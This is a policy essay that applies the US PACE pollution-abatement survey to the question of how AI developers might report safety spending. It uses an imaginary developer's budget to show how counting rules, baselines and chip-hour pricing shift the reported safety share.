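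Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its sale of shares, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the public version describes computing power as a single shared resource and doesn't explain how the company divides it. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026. If 6 per cent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that was about $356 million, or 4 per cent of all computing costs. But the July week may not have been typical, and internal use includes more than research.

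Anthropic has also disclosed that it temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in an effort that began in April 2026. Most teams had met the conditions for returning by early summer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports 5,300 employees at the end of September. The 150 engineers equal about 3 per cent of that total, and were probably a larger share of the staff in April. Anthropic did not give the cost of the effort or define what counted as safety work.

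Counting all 150 engineers would probably overstate the safety effort, since any software company pays for reliability and privacy. The count also excludes the researchers who moved from training to safeguards and security at the same time, and the product teams that stopped developing most new features. Anthropic gave no number for either group.

Outside researchers have proposed more regular reporting. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies track measures such as how researchers divide their time, partly to show whether automation speeds up capability work more than safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every computing job with its type, user, model and data, classify each job as capability work or something else, and publish the totals.

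Dean and Larsen believe that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to evade the rules. That error would hardly matter in their example of a company that uses 66 per cent of its computing power for capability research. It would matter far more for safety research, because the misclassified jobs could use as much computing power as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety.

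## What would the PACE rules report for an AI developer?

An imaginary AI developer that applied the PACE rules to its accounts could report from 3 to 29 per cent of its research and development (R&D) budget as safety spending for the same activities, depending on which rules it followed and whether it counted research. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between the PACE survey and AI safety spending, so this analysis is original.

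### One budget, five answers

Suppose the developer spends $1,000 million a year on R&D. Classifiers and monitoring cost $30 million, dangerous-capability tests $20 million and safety research $40 million. A post-training run, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, costs $200 million. It would cost $180 million without its safety aims, so those aims add $20 million. Everything else costs $710 million.

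| What the developer counts as safety | Total ($ million) | Share of R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers and monitoring only | 30 | 3% |
| The above plus capability tests | 50 | 5% |
| The above plus safety research | 90 | 9% |
| The above plus the incremental cost of post-training | 110 | 11% |
| The above, but with the whole post-training run | 290 | 29% |

The 3 per cent figure follows the 1999 form, whose pollution abatement line covered only treatment. Classifiers are the closest match to treatment, along with monitors that can block an action. Monitors that only keep records would count as testing. The 1994 and 2005 surveys also counted testing as abatement, which raises the figure to 5 per cent.

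A real PACE return would have left out the $40 million of research, because the survey excluded corporate research unless headquarters had billed the plant for it. This exclusion suited a survey of individual factories, but an AI developer has no separate factory, and it would remove more than a third of the $110 million. The next table therefore shows the result of each rule for the post-training run with and without research.

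| Rule for the post-training run | Amount counted ($ million) | Share without research | Share with research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 20 | 7% | 11% |
| 1992 fallback, safety not the main purpose | 0 | 5% | 9% |
| 1992 fallback, safety the main purpose | 200 | 25% | 29% |
| 2005 form and guidelines | 0 or 20 | 5% or 7% | 9% or 11% |

The choice of rule affects the overall share much more than the accuracy of the estimate does. If the developer puts the cost of the plain run at $189 million, which is 5 per cent too high, the increment falls from $20 million to $11 million. That is a large error in the measured cost of safety training, but it lowers the overall share only from 11 to 10 per cent. Declaring the whole run a safety project raises the share by 18 percentage points.

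The developer also has to decide what counts as R&D. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggests that transparency rules might apply to companies with about $1 billion a year of R&D or capital spending. Anthropic's later proposal to Congress, according to Quartz (2026), would cover companies that spend more than $1 billion on AI R&D or earn more than $500 million from AI. A developer near one of these spending thresholds would have a reason to define R&D narrowly, which would also raise its safety share. If the imaginary developer reclassified $200 million of product engineering as a running cost, its R&D would fall to $800 million and its safety share would rise from 11 to 14 per cent.

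### Pricing a run that never happened

A plant manager could ask an equipment maker for the price of a production line without pollution abatement features. Nobody will quote an AI developer a price for a training run without safety aims, but the developer could estimate the difference with two small models. It would train both in the same way, except that one run leaves out the safety examples and checks. If the runs cost $2.0 million and $1.8 million, the safety aims account for 10 per cent of the cost, which would be $20 million for the full $200 million run.

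Repeating the full run would be more accurate, but the developer would have to spend $180 million to measure a cost of $20 million. The small runs are affordable, but their costs may not rise in proportion to model size. Writing the safety examples takes the same staff time for a small model as for a large one, and a large model may misbehave in ways that a small one doesn't.

Some developers already produce a partial baseline. In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said it had evaluated "helpful-only" models when testing GPT-5.5 for misuse. A helpful-only model answers requests that the released model would refuse. Comparing the cost of the two versions could show what it costs to teach refusal. However, both versions have learned to follow instructions, so the comparison would leave out the cost of that training, which many researchers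 regard as part of safety.

The developer could also attach a purpose tag to each computing job and each block of staff time, much as plants gave capital projects an environmental code. Plants were more likely to keep such records if somebody regularly asked for them. Gallaher and colleagues found that some paper mills had begun tracking environmental costs because their trade association surveyed them, and that power stations' accounts followed federal categories, some of which were environmental. A yearly safety form might likewise lead developers to keep these records. Staff should tag a job before it starts, since plants often couldn't find out afterwards why headquarters had bought something.

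Tags don't determine how to split the cost of a job with two purposes. The developer might allocate the cost of the $200 million run by the share of training examples that concern safety. If that share is 15 per cent, it would report $30 million instead of $20 million, because this method counts as safety spending part of the cost of computers and engineers that the run needed anyway. Both methods are defensible, so a form would have to specify one.

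The baseline may also disappear, as it could for plants once nobody sold the plain line. If no developer shipped a model without safety training, even a company with no safety concerns would pay for the full $200 million run. The imaginary developer's safety share would then fall from 11 to 9 per cent, even though it trained its model the same way.

A form could prevent this by defining the baseline as a particular year's training method minus a listed set of safety steps. Like the plants with trash compactors, developers would also need to know whether the baseline removes the pressure from safety laws, from customers' demands, or only from their own concerns.

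### A handful of returns

The U.S. Census Bureau sent the 1999 PACE survey to some 21,000 plants, but a safety-spending form would go to very few companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, limits its blueprint for AI regulation to a "handful" of developers that exceed a computing-power threshold and spend more than $100 million a year. The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in its index.

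A large survey can tolerate inaccurate returns because independent errors partly cancel out. If each of *n* equally large companies is typically wrong by 30 per cent, the typical error in their total is

30% ÷ √n.

The error in the total is 0.2 per cent for 21,000 returns but 10 per cent for nine. Even 10 per cent is optimistic, because the largest developers would dominate the total and might all make the same mistake. Most readers would also want to compare developers, so each return would have to be accurate by itself.

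The Census Bureau guaranteed plants confidentiality, but that is also harder to preserve for AI developers. If only two developers reported and a regulator published the total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. A workable form would probably need a short public statement and a longer confidential return with staff numbers and computing records.

A government office that already receives sensitive reports could collect the confidential part. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of AI, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those reports cover risk, not spending, but adding a spending report would be easier than setting up a new office.

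Outside checking is easier with so few companies. RTI sent an engineer and an economist to 18 plants, twice the number of developers in the Future of Life Institute's index. Nobody could have sent them to 21,000 plants, but an auditor could visit every AI developer every year.

The form would probably have to be compulsory, as the PACE survey was. Only five of the nine developers answered the Future of Life Institute's voluntary survey. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only three to receive failing grades, were among the four that did not. Taking part was one of the 37 indicators behind the grades, so the grades partly reflect whether a developer answered. If developers with weak safety programmes are the least likely to reply, an average of voluntary returns will overstate what the industry spends on safety.

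### A reason to report more

Plants gained little by exaggerating their abatement costs, since their returns were confidential. A developer could use a high published safety share to attract staff and customers or to argue against regulation. The imaginary developer would have to move $180 million from other uses into safety work to raise its share from 11 to 29 per cent. It could also report 29 per cent at no cost by calling its post-training run a safety project.

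ARI argues that security and safety research benefits the public but doesn't necessarily benefit the developer financially. If so, developers have even more reason to relabel other spending as safety spending, because they get credit for safety work they haven't paid for. The Future of Life Institute reports that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct. It concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice, and a self-reported spending share could easily be unreliable too.

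Developers might therefore overstate their safety spending, whereas plants in the PACE survey needed reminders of abatement costs they might forget. Developers would need a clear list of costs to exclude.

The form should also report joint training on a separate line, outside the main total. An auditor could then focus on work that had changed category since the previous year, such as the work of a product team renamed to include "safety".

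*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting and suggests that auditors approved by regulators could help to detect it. The sanctions would have to be large enough to deter misreporting. METR notes that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own safety framework. That maximum is 0.1 per cent of the imaginary developer's R&D budget.

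### Shared computing power

Safety and product teams often use the same computers, much as a plant's dust filters and production machines share an electricity supply. Staff at plants without separate meters told RTI that they couldn't justify the expense of installing them, because metering would do little or nothing for productivity. Developers have a better reason to keep records, because computing power is one of their largest costs and they want to know which team is using it.

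Pricing that use is harder. Suppose safety researchers use 5 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. If the developer owns its chips and they cost $1.50 an hour to run and replace, the total is $7.5 million. At a rental price of $4 an hour, it is $20 million. The developer could raise its safety share by charging safety jobs the rental price and all other jobs the lower one.

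A form should ask for chip-hours as well as dollars and require one price for all jobs. An auditor could compare the total hours in the job records with the total capacity of the data centres to find hours that the developer had counted twice or left out. The developer should report the cost of each chip as either a purchase or depreciation, not both.

### Research that pays off later

The PACE survey offers no model for how safety research produces benefits. A scrubber reduces emissions as soon as the plant switches it on, but safety research may take years to produce a useful method, or may never produce one, and other developers may benefit as much as the one that paid for it.

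Gallaher and colleagues point out that one year's capital spending may be an unknown fraction of what a pollution control device cost, so anyone studying the cost of a regulation has to look at several years. An AI developer's research spending should also be judged over several years. A form could show it on its own line for each of the past five years, without trying to match it to the models released in those years. An auditor could confirm that the developer spent the money on the stated projects, but not that the projects will make future models safer.

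Some research money also comes from outside the developer's budget. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and "AI resilience". The foundation promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months of March 2026. This money resembles spending by a headquarters that doesn't charge the plant for it. If a foundation linked to the imaginary developer gave outside researchers $50 million and the developer added this to its own $110 million, its safety share would rise from 11 to 16 per cent of its budget, even though that budget had not paid for the grants. Reporting the grants on a separate line would avoid this confusion.

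### What the form could ask

The imaginary developer might fill in a form like this:

| Question | Answer | Reason from the PACE survey |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these safety practices did you use? | A list of yes/no answers | A "yes" without a cost reveals a missing figure |
| Classifiers and monitoring | $30 million | Separate equipment was the easiest cost to check |
| Capability tests | $20 million | The treatment of testing changed between surveys |
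| Safety research | $40 million | The survey left research out |
| Training with safety aims: full cost, baseline and method | $200 million, $180 million, small comparison runs | Readers couldn't always tell full costs from increments |
| Savings or income from safety work | Reported separately | Some abatement paid for itself |
| Safety grants from linked organisations | None | Spending outside the plant didn't count |
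| Total R&D spending and chip-hours | $1,000 million and the hours used | A share needs a defined total |

With these answers, a reader could calculate any of the five shares, which range from 3 to 29 per cent, rather than relying on the one the developer chose to publish.

The form should have a box for "zero" but not one for "don't know". RTI's expert panel opposed a "don't know" box because it made it easy for plants to avoid estimating, and because the panel preferred a plant's rough estimate to one made by the Census Bureau. Several plants said they seldom used the box for fear of looking badly managed. Instead of ticking such a box, a developer could state how it made each estimate and how uncertain the estimate is.

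The PACE panel considered asking how much of the spending was voluntary but rejected the question, because companies often invest voluntarily to gain a competitive advantage or to prepare for future rules, and these investments would be hard to separate from those made for profit. AI developers would have the same trouble. A company may train a model to refuse dangerous requests because it is worried about them, because customers insist or because it expects a law.

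### Is a disputed figure better than none?

A critic could reasonably say that such a form would do more harm than good. If one developer reports 9 per cent and another 29 per cent, journalists and legislators will probably conclude that the second takes safety more seriously, even if the two do identical work. Without a figure, people at least know that they can't tell which developer takes safety more seriously. A published share could also become a target, which a developer could meet by funding expensive safety projects that achieve little.

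The main reply is that an imperfect figure can still show change if the developer calculates it the same way every year. RTI's panel thought that even a PACE survey question that missed some costs could be valuable as a consistent "proxy". The Future of Life Institute also kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition of its index so that readers could follow each company over time.

If the imaginary developer halved its spending on capability tests and safety research and moved the $30 million saved to product work, the 9 per cent share would fall to 6, the 11 per cent share to 8 and the 29 per cent share to 26. People who disagree about which of these three definitions is right would still see the same cut of 3 percentage points. But the narrowest share would stay at 3 per cent, because it covers only classifiers and monitoring.

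A consistent figure can also show a change in safety spending that didn't happen. If the developer spends $15 million less on classifiers and $15 million more on training that reduces the need for them, the 9 per cent share falls to 7.5 per cent. The share that includes the incremental cost of training stays at 11 per cent. The same problem arises when a plant replaces its scrubber with a cleaner production line. This is a good reason to collect the incremental estimate, even though it is uncertain.

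Consistency across years has little value if the answers are guesses. RTI's panel had kept the question about hazardous pollution in the pretest mainly for comparability with earlier years, but many of the answers to it were guesses. Improvements in record-keeping can also make a series harder to interpret. Gallaher and colleagues warn that reported costs may become less erratic as accounting systems improve, even if companies don't change what they do.

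Regulators would also need to revise the form as training methods change. They could ask all developers to complete both the old and new forms for the same year, to avoid a break like the one Becker and Shadbegian documented between the 1994 and 1999 PACE surveys.

These are arguments for publishing the separate amounts each year, but not for using a single percentage to rank developers or set a legal minimum. Readers could use the amounts to see whether a company had cut its spending on testing or research. To compare what two companies spent on safety training, they would also need to know that an auditor had applied the same baseline to both.
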